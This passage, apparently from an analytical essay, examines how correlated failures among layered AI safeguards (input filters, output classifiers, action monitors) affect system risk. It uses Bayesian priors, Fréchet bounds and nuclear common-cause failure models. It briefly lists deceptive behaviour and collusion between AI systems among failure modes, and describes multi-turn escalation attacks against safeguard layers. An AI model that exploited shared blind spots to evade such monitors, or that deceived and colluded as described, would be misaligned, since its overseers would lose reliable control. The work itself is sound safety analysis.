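# Bayesian priors on the dependence between layered AI safeguards

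## Why the risk of a safeguard stack depends on how its layers fail together

A safeguard stack is a set of protections, called layers, that a developer places around an AI model so that a harmful request must get past all of them to do damage. An input filter may screen the prompt, a classifier may check the model's answer, and a second model may check each action that an AI agent proposes. A layer misses when it fails to stop a harmful request or action, and the system risk is the probability that every layer misses the same one.

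Developers can test each layer separately to estimate its miss rate fairly well. But the risk of the whole system depends heavily on how often the layers miss together, which is much harder to measure. One proposal is to take a Bayesian approach, in which an analyst writes down a probability distribution over the strength of the dependence between the layers before seeing joint test results, then revises it as results arrive. The common alternatives are cruder, assuming either that the layers fail independently or that they are certain to fail together.

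Stacking safeguards is older than AI, and safety engineers call it defence in depth. Nuclear power is the standard example, since plants need reliable normal operation and also surveillance and emergency plans for when it fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate the idea with the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each protection is a slice with holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up. They think AI developers need this approach because no single technique is reliable enough when the possible harm is catastrophic.

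*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes five current practices: filtering training data, post-training, monitoring, access control and pre-deployment evaluation. Not all of them are layers in the strict sense. An evaluation, for instance, informs the decision to release a model but does not block requests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a stack that changes with the stage of development. During training, when the company is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies on monitoring and sandboxes (closed computing environments). After deployment, it relies more on alignment and system-level controls.

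### What a safety case claims for a stack

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and AI developers have begun to ask for them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal OpenAI called an "aspirational north star" while acknowledging how hard it would be to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines do not cover deployment, as The Indian Express pointed out in *How OpenAI plans to make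 training AI models safer*. By November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases.

A quantitative safety case that relies on a stack of safeguards must estimate the whole stack's failure rate from those of its layers. Multiplying the layers' rates is tempting, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal architecture for AI agents, states the condition for doing so. If the safeguards fail independently, one can multiply their miss rates to get the chance that an unlawful act gets past the whole stack. Two events are independent when one happening doesn't change the probability of the other.

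The risk that every layer fails depends heavily on whether the failures are independent. Dung and Mai imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is 1 in 10, the same as with one technique.

Designers can try to meet the condition by making their safeguards different from one another. The architecture in *Law at the Speed of AI* spreads them over different mechanisms, models and organisations, which seems sensible. But the fact that safeguards are built differently is weak evidence that they fail differently. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) criticise work on combined defences for language models for arguing from how different the mechanisms look, and say that nobody had measured the condition for any pair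 of such safeguards. They add that it may not hold, because filters, probes and other layers that look quite different may all wrap the same underlying model. An input that pushes the model away from its usual safe behaviour may then disrupt several of them at once.

### Two layers and four outcomes

Take two layers that each miss 1% of harmful requests, and suppose that both see the same requests. Every request then has one of four outcomes. Write p1 and p2 for the two miss rates and r for the system risk, the probability that both layers miss:

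| | Layer 2 misses | Layer 2 stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Layer 1 misses** | r | p1 − r | p1 |
| **Layer 1 stops** | p2 − r | 1 − p1 − p2 + r | 1 − p1 |
| **Total** | p2 | 1 − p2 | 1 |

Testing each layer separately gives the totals at the edges of the table but not r, because the same totals are compatible with very different values of r. An analyst who has r can find the other three cells by subtraction.

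Two layers each miss 100 out of 10,000 harmful requests. If their failures are independent, both layers miss 1 request, each misses another 99 that the other stops, and both stop the remaining 9,801, so the system risk is 1 in 10,000. If their failures are completely dependent, both layers miss the same 100 requests and stop the other 9,900, so the system risk is 1 in 100. Testing each layer separately can't distinguish these cases, because each layer misses 100 requests in both.

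The separate miss rates leave more undetermined as a stack gets longer. N layers have 2^N possible combinations of misses and stops, and 2^N − N − 1 numbers remain unknown after each layer's miss rate is measured, which is four for three layers and 1,013 for ten. Even complete data on all three pairs in a three-layer stack leave one number unknown, the probability that all three layers miss.

It takes only a small shared weakness to move the system risk a long way. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on safety at the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, gives a formula for two barriers with a common cause, meaning one shared weakness or event that makes both fail together. If c is the probability of the common cause, and f1 and f2 are the probabilities that the barriers fail for reasons of their own, then

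joint failure probability ≈ c + (1 − c) × f1 × f2.

Suppose that two layers each miss 1% of harmful requests, and that 1 harmful request in 1,000 exploits a blind spot they share, perhaps an obscure language. If their other misses are independent, both layers miss about 11 harmful requests in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 if all their misses were independent. The blind spot causes more than nine-tenths of these joint misses, even though it accounts for only a tenth of each layer's misses.

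### Two ways to express the dependence

A dependence parameter is any number that, together with the separate miss rates, helps to fix the system risk. The easiest to interpret is the conditional miss rate, q: the probability that the second layer misses a request, given that the first has missed it. By definition q = r / p1, so

system risk = p1 × q.

OpenAI says that if one layer of its stack fails, others help. In a stack of two, the conditional miss rate, q, is how often the second layer fails when the first has failed. If the layers fail independently, q equals the second layer's ordinary miss rate, here 1%. If their failures are completely dependent, q is 100%.

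The other common measure is phi, the correlation between the two layers' miss indicators. A miss indicator is a variable that equals 1 when the layer misses and 0 when it stops the request. The covariance of the two indicators is r − p1 × p2, the amount by which the system risk exceeds the independent figure. Each indicator has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), where p is that layer's miss rate. Phi is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and rearranging gives the identity that Alotaibi and Ahmed use for a stack of two:

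system risk = p1 × p2 + phi × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2)).

Setting phi to zero gives back the product rule. For two layers that each miss 1%, the identity reduces to 0.0001 + 0.0099 × phi, and the two measures line up as follows:

| Conditional miss rate q | Phi | Joint misses per 10,000 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independence) | 0 | 1 |
| 2% | 0.01 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.49 | 50 |
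| 100% (complete dependence) | 1 | 100 |

Small correlations between the layers' failures raise the system risk substantially here. A phi of 0.01 doubles it, and a phi of 0.09, which many researchers would dismiss as weak, multiplies it by ten. These increases are large because the system risk would be only 1 in 10,000 if the layers failed independently, and correlation adds phi times roughly 1 in 100.

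A second layer still reduces risk as long as it stops anything that the first lets through. Alotaibi and Ahmed express this reduction as p1 × (1 − q). With q at 10%, the second layer removes nine-tenths of the risk that the first leaves. A developer would therefore have good reason to install it, but would be wrong to claim a system risk of 1 in 10,000.

Phi can reach 1 only when the two miss rates are equal, so comparing it across pairs of layers with different miss rates can mislead. Suppose the first layer misses 1% and the second misses 5%, including everything the first misses. The second layer then adds no protection, yet phi is only about 0.44. This problem does not affect q, which is 100% in this case.

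The identity also assumes that both layers evaluate the same input. Many real stacks run their layers in sequence, and an early layer that rewrites the prompt or adds an instruction to it changes the next layer's input. The conditional miss rate can still describe such a stack if testers measure the second layer on the input that reaches it.

### How far the separate miss rates can go

Without any information on dependence, the separate rates still confine the system risk to a range, which statisticians call the Fréchet bounds:

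max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ system risk ≤ min(p1, p2).

The upper bound is the better layer's miss rate, because any request that both layers miss is one that the better layer misses. The lower bound is above zero only when the two miss rates add up to more than 100%, so that some misses have to overlap. For example, if one layer misses 60% of requests and the other misses 70%, both must miss at least 30% of the same requests. If each layer misses 1% of requests, the share that both miss can be anywhere from 0 to 1%.

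The risk under independence is almost at the bottom of that range. If each layer stopped everything the other missed, the risk would be at most 1 in 10,000 lower, whereas layers that tend to fail together could raise it by as much as 99 in 10,000. An analyst who assumes independence for lack of data is therefore assuming something close to the best case, even though the assumption sounds neutral.

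Bounds of this kind already appear in work on AI agents, though sometimes for an event other than the failure of every layer. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) considers a caregiver robot whose three layers hold with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. From these rates alone, the probability that all three hold is at least 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77. This bound is relevant to a design in which every layer has to work, and subtracting it from one does not give the system risk of a stack in which any single layer suffices. For such a stack, the same rates allow a system risk of up to 5%, the failure rate of the best layer, while independence would give 0.04%. The paper's illustrative value for a triple failure is 0.4%, which is ten times the figure under independence but well below the 5% maximum.

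### Learning about the dependence from tests

Bayesian statistics describes an analyst's uncertainty about q with a probability distribution. The distribution before seeing the data is the prior. For each possible value of q, the likelihood is the probability of the observed test results if that value were true. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives the posterior. The posterior assigns more probability than the prior to values of q that made the results relatively probable.

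Most test requests provide no information about q, because the first layer stops them. Only informative failures, the shared test inputs that the first layer missed, provide evidence about q. Suppose there are n informative failures and the second layer misses k of them. If each is a separate trial with the same probability q that the second layer also misses it, the likelihood is proportional to q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k), just as for a coin that lands heads with probability q.

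Analysts usually pair this likelihood with a Beta distribution, a family of curves over the numbers between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, a and b, set its shape: the density is proportional to q^(a − 1) × (1 − q)^(b − 1), and the mean is a / (a + b). When the analyst multiplies it by the likelihood, the exponents add. The posterior is another Beta distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b, so

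posterior mean of q = (a + k) / (a + b + n).

The prior therefore acts like a + b earlier observations, of which a were joint misses and b were stops. The larger a + b is, the more data it takes to shift the estimate. When n equals a + b, the prior and the data have equal weight.

Suppose an analyst starts with a Beta(1, 9) prior on q, the probability that the second layer misses a harmful request that the first layer missed. The prior mean is 10%, so if the first layer is known to miss 1% of harmful requests, the expected system risk before joint testing is 10 in 10,000. Testers then send 10,000 harmful requests to the stack. The first layer misses 100, and the second layer misses 3 of those. The posterior mean of q is (1 + 3) / (10 + 100), or about 3.6%, which lowers the expected system risk to about 3.6 in 10,000. This is less than half the prior figure but still more than three times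 what the risk would be if the layers failed independently.

Collecting such data takes many harmful test requests. At a 1% miss rate, it takes about 100 to produce one informative failure, and about 10,000 to produce one joint miss if the layers are independent. Better layers fail less often, so testing them yields less evidence about their dependence. The update also depends on the test requests resembling those the stack will receive in use, which is doubtful when attackers adapt to the safeguards.

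There are three main views on how a safety case should handle the unknown dependence between layers. The first is to assume independence, the worst case or a few stated scenarios, and report the resulting system risk. The second is to put a single prior on the dependence, update it on any available joint tests and report the posterior. The third is to update a set of priors and report the range of answers, on the grounds that no single prior is defensible with so little evidence.

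## The case for fixing the dependence: independence, the worst case or a few scenarios

The simplest way to handle an unknown dependence is to fix it, by choosing one or more values for the conditional miss rate, q, and calculating the system risk from each. The analyst doesn't have to defend a probability distribution, and anyone can redo the arithmetic.

### Assuming independence

Assuming independence requires only one number per layer, its miss rate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that everyone recommends layers without saying what a layer is worth, and it treats the product of the miss rates as a claim that an analyst can state, compute and correct where independence fails. Such a claim has the advantage that joint tests could refute it. Suppose a developer reports a system risk of 1 in 10,000 for two layers that each miss 1%. If 10,000 harmful test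 requests produced ten joint misses instead of the expected one, the claim would be very hard to defend.

Safeguards that use different mechanisms can also fail independently. A handwritten rule that stops an agent from deleting files works the same way however an attacker words the prompt, whereas a persuasive prompt may mislead a language model that judges the same action. Some of the evidence against independence comes from layers with a lot in common. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) points out that in the seven-layer stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, every layer they measured depended on the target model, and none was a set of handwritten rules. Their results are therefore weak evidence about a rule paired with an AI judge.

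Layers that share less seem to fail together less. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one AI agent handed work to another, and varied how much the two had in common. When both agents ran the same model, they failed together on 90% of the missions on which either failed. If they failed equally often, q was about 95%. Giving the second agent a different model reduced the association significantly, but using one from a different vendor made no significant further difference. These agents were doing tasks, not screening requests, so the figures don't carry over directly to safeguards.

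A weaker association is still not independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. It also cites a preprint by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve AI models write programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs gave less than half the reliability gain that independent failures would have given.

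The effect of wrongly assuming independence depends on what counts as a failure. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) considers two steps that each fail 5% of the time. Under independence, at least one fails 9.75% of the time and both fail 0.25% of the time. At the correlation measured in the paper, the figures are 8.3% and 1.67%. Assuming independence therefore slightly overstates the risk for a chain that breaks when any step fails, but understates it by a factor of almost seven for a safeguard stack, which breaks only when every layer fails.

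### Shared failure modes among alignment techniques

There are also conceptual reasons to doubt that failure rates can be multiplied. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques, which are methods for making a model's own behaviour safe, against seven failure modes. They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. The seven are:

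- developers' unwillingness or inability to pay the cost of safety
- extreme or sudden gains in capability
- deceptive behaviour that emerges early in a model's development
- collusion between AI systems
- emergent misalignment, where narrow training (on insecure code, for example) makes a model behave badly much more widely
- tasks whose results are about as hard to evaluate as to produce
- dangerous generalisation from alignment training

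| Technique | How it works | Failure modes that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Trains a model on people's ratings | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Trains a model on an AI's ratings | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Trains a strong model under a weaker supervisor | 6 |
| AI debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
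| Representation engineering | Finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Aims for a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and the results train a stronger one | 2 |

The two feedback methods and weak-to-strong generalisation are the easiest to add to today's models, but they share five failure modes. Debate and representation engineering share only dangerous generalisation, which threatens every technique on the list except Scientist AI, so they look like a better pair but are still not independent. Suppose a developer stacks the six threatened techniques, each with a failure rate of 10%, and multiplies the rates to get a joint failure rate of 1 in a million. If there is a 1% chance that dangerous generalisation makes all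 six fail, the true rate is at least 1 in 100.

Dung and Mai's analysis is conceptual, and they call it exploratory. They don't estimate how likely each failure mode is, or how often a technique fails when one occurs. A shared failure mode is therefore a reason not to multiply failure probabilities, but it doesn't show how large the error would be. Some of the ratings are also debatable. In the table, for instance, deception and collusion aren't marked as failure modes of iterated amplification, but the text says that its AIs may be prone to both. Most of these techniques also shape a model during training, so they aren't layers that screen requests.

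### Assuming the worst case

An analyst who assumes the worst sets the system risk at the upper Fréchet bound, which is the miss rate of the best layer. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) generalizes this method for cases where the analyst can't defend any particular copula (a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one). The analyst divides the possible outcomes into cells and finds the highest and lowest result in each. A linear program then assigns probability to the cells so that the overall result is as bad as the known distributions allow. With two layers, the cells are the four combinations of misses and stops, and the program puts as much probability as it can into the cell where both layers miss.

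The worst-case bound requires no assumption about dependence, so a developer can't choose one to get a convenient answer. A developer could still test each layer on easy requests, but that would distort the results of every method. The bound also holds whatever makes the layers fail together, including a shared weakness nobody has thought of, as long as each layer's miss rate remains accurate.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), an assurance method for deployed AI systems, assumes the worst case under the Fréchet bounds unless there is evidence of independence. It also credits a safeguard only after someone has shown that the safeguard works under realistic failure. This seems like the right burden of proof for a safety case, since the developer benefits from a lower risk estimate. But *R-BED* is a specification by a single independent researcher, and Srivastava says that nobody has validated it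 empirically.

### Comparing a few scenarios

An analyst who finds both extremes implausible can calculate the system risk at several levels of dependence and report every result. Readers can then see how much the assumed dependence matters and use the result they find most credible. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* does something similar for its caregiver robot. It assumes that each pair of layers fails together 2% of the time, compared with 0.4% to 0.8% under independence, and labels all its figures illustrative.

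Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, gives a fuller example, a proposed seven-layer defence for government chatbots. Patil considers an attacker who escalates gradually over many turns and faces four of the layers. The estimated chances of getting past them are 30% for a filter that analyses meaning, 15% for a monitor that tracks the state of the conversation, 20% for an anomaly detector and 5% for human reviewers. Under independence the attack succeeds 0.045% of the time. Patil then introduces a correlation factor, ρ, through the formula

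combined success rate = (rate under independence)^(1 − ρ) × (worst layer's rate)^ρ.

| Correlation factor ρ | Success rate printed in *CivicShield* | Success rate recalculated from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045% | 0.045% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 0.32% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.7 | 8.2% | 4.3% |

The printed figures don't follow from the formula. No value for the worst layer could produce 0.8% or 3.5%, since even a layer that stopped nothing would give only 0.45% and 2.1%. The 8.2% is also too high if human reviewers, the best layer, miss only 5% of these attacks, because the four layers together can't miss more than that, however dependent they are. The formula exceeds that limit once ρ is above about 0.72, because its result approaches the worst layer's 30% as ρ rises.

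Patil measured none of the inputs. The four rates are estimates "based on the literature", and Patil acknowledges that the correlation factor is also an estimate and that the results need empirical validation. The paper includes a simulation with 1,436 scenarios, but the simulation leaves out human review and has some dependence built in, because the monitor's risk score rises half as fast when the meaning filter finds little sign of an attack.

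The 5% miss rate for human review is probably the weakest input. Patil justifies it by saying that reviewers catch most flagged cases, but an attack that gets past the automated layers may never be flagged, and then no reviewer would see it. The human layer's true miss rate could therefore be well above 5%, and the product of the four rates would be too low even if the correlation were zero.

A table with correct arithmetic can still mislead readers who don't know what its author means by correlation. For two layers that each miss 1%, a correlation of 0.3 gives a system risk of about 4 in 10,000 under Patil's formula. If 0.3 is instead phi, the correlation between the layers' misses, the system risk is about 31 in 10,000.

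### Objections and replies

Critics of the worst-case assumption object that it gives no credit to a second layer that is no better than the first. In the running example, the system risk is 1 in 100 whether the developer installs one layer, two or ten. Even if the second layer stopped nine-tenths of the requests that get past the first, the safety case would show no improvement. Defenders accept this but reply that a developer can earn the credit by testing. Srivastava asks for tests of how often harm follows a failure, which for two layers means measuring q.

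Another complaint is that the range of possible answers is too wide to be useful. The worst case in the running example is 100 times the figure under independence, so a regulator who will accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 can't tell whether the stack passes. Bhardwaj and colleagues make the same complaint about pipelines in which every component has to work. If four components each work 75% of the time, they might never all work at once, so without further information the pipeline's guaranteed reliability is zero.

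They keep the bounds but add joint test results, then calculate the worst case consistent with the measured joint frequencies, allowing for sampling error. On data from a four-stage pipeline, using fourteen measured quantities instead of ten raised the guaranteed reliability from about 25% to 41%. The same approach gives useful answers for safeguards without a prior. Suppose testers find 100 requests that the first layer misses, and the second layer misses 3 of them. The exact 95% confidence interval for q runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. If the first layer's miss rate is exactly 1%, the corresponding range for the system risk is 0.6 to 8.5 in 10,000.

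But the necessary data may not exist for the best safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that a correlation is undefined if one layer never fails in testing, and that their kind of analysis is uninformative where defences are strong. In Patil's simulation, the conversation monitor caught all 40 of the gradually escalating attacks, so it had no misses on them to correlate with another layer's.

Defenders of fixed assumptions reply that if testers have seen almost no joint failures, the range is wide because nobody knows the answer, and a prior would hide that ignorance behind a precise-looking number. I find this persuasive when there is no relevant evidence, but less so when there is some the bounds can't use, such as results from similar safeguards.

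Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that a confidence bound calculated from a fitted model of dependence can become less trustworthy as data accumulate. More data narrow the interval around the model's estimate, but if the model has the wrong form, the estimate doesn't get closer to the truth. A prior on the model's parameter would not fix this. With two layers, putting the prior on q itself avoids the problem, because q and the two miss rates determine the probabilities of all four outcomes. Larger stacks usually need a model to fill in the combinations that nobody has measured.

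A different objection to scenario tables is that readers can't tell how likely each row is. Patil describes a correlation of 0.3 as optimistic, 0.5 as conservative and 0.7 as pessimistic, and calls all three realistic. These labels are rough judgements of probability. Patil also argues that layers borrowed from different fields should have low correlations because they respond to different features of a conversation, but the estimates of how much those features overlap are not measurements either. Patil acknowledges that three of the four layers in the table rely on the meaning of language and could fail together.

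An analyst who argues that some rows are more plausible than others is already weighting them, so it is fair to ask why the analyst shouldn't write the weights down. The best reason is probably that a regulator may not trust the developer's weights and can apply its own to a table without them.

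## The case for a single prior, and how nuclear risk analysis builds one

A regulator given a table of scenarios still has to accept or reject the safeguard stack. Supporters of a single prior want the analyst to weight the scenarios with stated probabilities, so that the regulator can base the decision on them. Nuclear risk analysts already do this for redundant pumps, valves and generators, so their experience helps show what a workable prior requires.

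### Expected system risk

Suppose an analyst is 95% sure that two layers fail independently and gives the remaining 5% to complete dependence. For two layers that each miss 1%, the system risk is then either 1 or 100 in 10,000. The expected system risk is the average of these figures, weighted by their probabilities:

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95 in 10,000.

This is about six times the risk under independence, so an analyst who assumes independence because they think it very likely understates the expected risk by that factor. The 5% weight on complete dependence accounts for 84% of the expected risk. Out of a million harmful requests, the expected number that get through is about 595, although the true number is probably close to 100 and might be close to 10,000.

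The regulator can also make a decision by comparing the expected risk with a limit. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, the stack passes as long as the weight on complete dependence is below about 9%. The developer and the regulator may still disagree about the exact weight, but they know the decision depends only on whether it is below that threshold.

A prior can also use partial knowledge about shared causes. For example, an analyst might see a 30% chance that two layers share a weakness, in which case the second layer would miss 30% of what the first misses, and otherwise treat the layers as independent. The expected value of q, the conditional miss rate, is then 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 9.7%, and the expected system risk is 9.7 in 10,000. If the developer then rebuilds one layer on an unrelated model and the analyst lowers the chance of a shared weakness to 10%, the expected risk falls to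 3.9 in 10,000. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the change is hard to dispute. An analyst who assumed either independence or the worst case would report no change.

Some decisions require the whole distribution, not just the average risk. Suppose an attacker makes 100 separate attempts and a single success would be a catastrophe. The probability that at least one attempt succeeds is about 1% under independence and 63% under complete dependence, so the 95–5 mixture gives 4.1%. Using the average risk of 5.95 in 10,000 in the same calculation would give 5.8%, which is too high.

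The two-point mixture shows the arithmetic clearly but would be a poor prior in practice. A single request that the first layer misses and the second stops would rule out complete dependence, and a single joint miss would raise its weight from 5% to 84%. A Beta distribution responds more gradually because it spreads the weight over all values of q.

None of this says where the 5% should come from. Nuclear analysts get their answer mainly from records of past failures.

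### The alpha-factor model

Nuclear plants often install more components than a job needs, but a common cause can disable more than one of them. Analysts usually have plenty of data on how often single components fail but very little on how often they fail together. *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) explains how the alpha-factor model separates these two kinds of evidence.

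Analysts estimate the total failure rate, λt, from the plentiful data and the alpha-factors from the scarce data. λt is how often one component fails, alone or with others. In a group of k components, αj is the share of failure events that involve exactly j of them, so the alpha-factors add up to 1.

The standard model assumes that all k components have the same failure rates. An analyst can then work out the joint failure rates in four steps:

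1. Counting each component's failures separately, the group has k × λt component failures per year.
2. The average failure event involves m = α1 + 2α2 + … + kαk components, so the group has k × λt / m failure events per year.
3. A share αj of those events involves exactly j components.
4. There are C(k, j) ways to choose j components from k, and each choice is equally likely to be the one that fails.

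The rate at which one particular set of j components fails together, with no others, is therefore

λj = αj × k × λt / (m × C(k, j)).

For two components this simplifies to λ2 = 2α2 / (1 + α2) × λt.

The same algebra works for two layers with equal miss rates if the analyst counts misses per harmful request instead of failures per year. The total failure rate becomes the miss rate, λ2 becomes the system risk, and q equals 2α2 / (1 + α2), so an alpha-factor of 5% means that q is about 9.5%. Even independent layers have an α2 above zero, because they judge the same request and sometimes both miss it. If each independently misses 1% of requests, at least one misses 199 requests in 10,000 and both miss 1, so α2 is about 0.5%. In the nuclear model, independence would make α2 zero, because the model treats failures as instants in continuous time with immediate repair, and two independent failures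 never happen at exactly the same instant.

For the alpha-factors, analysts use a Dirichlet prior, which extends the Beta distribution from two outcomes to k. Its density is proportional to

α1^(s × t1 − 1) × α2^(s × t2 − 1) × … × αk^(s × tk − 1).

Here tj is the prior mean of αj, and s is the learning parameter, the weight of the prior in equivalent observations. If the analyst then sees N failure events, nj of which involve exactly j components, the result is

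posterior mean of αj = (nj + s × tj) / (N + s).

This is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed share, with weights s and N. For two components, it is the Beta update again, with a = s × t2 and b = s × t1. Analysts need the prior because larger joint failures are so rare that their counts are often zero. Raw proportions would then give a zero probability of the plant losing all its components at once.

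### Where the American priors come from

Idaho National Laboratory and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keep a database of common-cause failures at American nuclear plants. Analysts read failure reports and score each event on how badly each component had degraded, how close together in time the failures occurred and how likely they were to share a cause. The scores can be fractions, so an ambiguous event may count as a tenth of a double failure. Two analysts check each event, a risk analyst reviews the results, and experts from outside the laboratory review them last.

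The laboratory pools these events to build generic priors for any type of component. Pooling requires another judgement, because a failure in a group of four components isn't direct evidence about a group of two. Analysts therefore convert events from one group size to another, which is called mapping. Mapping to a larger group creates pseudo-events that nobody observed, and their number depends on an assumed probability that a shock disables each component. In its 2003 update, the NRC lowered the recommended value from 0.85 to 0.50 because it had found the old one too conservative.

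Ma, Schroeder and Smith revised the priors in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (2018), using data from 1997 to 2015 that contained 268 common-cause events and about 7,493 independent failures. For a group of two, their prior on α2 is Beta(0.469, 22.4), with a mean of 2.05%. Although it was built from thousands of failure events, the prior is equivalent to only about 23, because the method fixes the mean and otherwise makes the distribution as wide as it can. That seems sensible, since analysts will apply the prior to components unlike many of those in the data.

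The prior mean has moved a good deal between versions:

| Version | Years of data | Prior mean of α2, group of two |
|---|---|---|
| NRC guidelines of 1998 | 1980–1995 | 4.70% |
| 2003 update | 1985–2003 | 3.09% |
| 2005 update | 1991–2005 | 4.06% |
| 2007 update | 1991–2007 | 2.57% |
| 2010 white paper | 1995–2005 | 1.75% |
| Ma and colleagues | 1997–2015 | 2.05% |

The highest mean is 2.7 times the lowest. The mean fell from 4.06% to 2.57% as two more years of data were added, and outsiders couldn't check why because the laboratory had not published its procedure. The prior mean for losing all eight components in a group of eight fell much more, by a factor of about 65 between the first two versions. Ma and colleagues found that the laboratory's software was still using the 2005 prior, although the annual reports since 2007 had printed a different one. Even an official prior with several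 layers of review can therefore be hard to trace.

Much of this matters little when data are abundant. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors and Causal Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) works through an update for motor-driven pumps that fail to start. The update starts from the 2005 prior, which has a mean of 4.1% and carries as much weight as about 11 failure events. The pump records contain 7.25 double failures in about 462 events, and the posterior mean is 1.62%. Starting from the newer prior, which has half the mean, would give 1.59%. Some of the pump failures appear to be counted twice, since the prior uses data from 1991 to 2005 and the pump records seem to run from 1997 to 2015, but the prior has too little weight for this to change the result much.

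### Current practice and its limits

A generic prior can be badly wrong for a particular kind of component. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that prior means are 40–70% below the generic ones for pumps and generators, but about two to three times as high as the generic ones for strainers, which keep debris out of cooling water. It recommends component-specific priors for the next update.

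Analysts have also tried to separate failures by cause. The Causal Alpha Factor Method calculates separate alpha-factors for causes such as design, environment and human action. A regulator who knows why one pump failed can then ask how often that cause also disables a second pump. In principle, an AI developer with partial knowledge of what causes its safeguards to fail together would want the same breakdown.

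In practice the data are often too limited. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, point out that the database allows only one cause per event, though failures often have several. The coding is also inconsistent. For one event, the joint record lists a manufacturing error as the cause, while the record for one of the failed components lists wear. When analysts divide the data by component, failure mode, system and cause, some groups contain so few failures that the estimate depends mostly on the prior.

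About a quarter of the method's estimates have an error factor above 20. The error factor measures an estimate's spread, usually as the ratio of its 95th percentile to its median. Wishart and colleagues regard parameters with estimates this wide as undetermined. They would drop these parameters from future datasets and use another approach, such as expert elicitation, for any that a model still requires.

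As plants get safer, they produce fewer common-cause events to estimate from. Ma and colleagues count 164 such events from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, and they warn that the present method may soon be unable to give meaningful estimates.

Britain's Advanced Gas-cooled Reactors have been short of data from the start. Rowlands and El-Shanawany (2014), in *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models*, explain that many of the reactors' components don't appear in the international databases and that the fleet is too small to supply much data of its own. Preliminary estimates from British records alone put the alpha-factors for three or more components at zero. One option was to use the NRC's priors without updating them, which the NRC allows when no reasonable data exist. Another was to update those priors with the British records.

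A developer who borrows a prior has to match its assumptions. The NRC's alpha-factors assume that operators test redundant components at different times, while the British modelling software assumed that they test them together. For two components, the joint failure probability is α2 times the total failure probability under the first convention and almost twice that under the second. If a developer used the generic mean α2 of 2.05% for two layers that each miss 1%, the system risk would be about 2 or 4 in 10,000, depending on the convention. The second convention fits layers that judge the same request. But no one has given a reason to think that classifiers and filters fail together as often as valves and pumps do.

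Rowlands and El-Shanawany also tested a shortcut, updating each alpha-factor separately with its own Beta prior. Their hypothetical data for a group of four components had 14 failure events, of which eleven were single failures, two were double and one was triple. The four posterior means added up to about 1.12, but alpha-factors are shares and must add up to 1. Updating them together with a Dirichlet prior avoids this error. That method still gave a mean of 5.5% for the failure of all four components. The data contained no such failure, so that number came from the flat prior they chose.

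### Whether the method transfers to AI safeguards

An AI version of the nuclear method would start with a record of misses from many developers, coded by people with no stake in the result. There may be little to pool so far, given Alotaibi and Ahmed's remark that nobody had measured whether any pair of language-model safeguards fails independently. Joint misses are also harder to notice than failed pumps, since an operator finds out when a pump won't start. If the second layer stops a harmful request, the first layer's miss is revealed, but a request that both layers miss may leave no trace. Deployment records would then contain many single misses and few joint ones, and an analyst who didn't correct for this would set α2 too low. Deliberate testing avoids this problem because the testers know which requests are harmful.

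The standard model's assumption of identical components is another obstacle. Four pumps of the same make are close enough to identical, but an input filter and a human reviewer are not. Troffaes and Blake (2013), in *A Robust Data Driven Approach to Quantifying Common-Cause Failure in Power Networks*, relax the assumption for two components with different failure rates, λA and λB:

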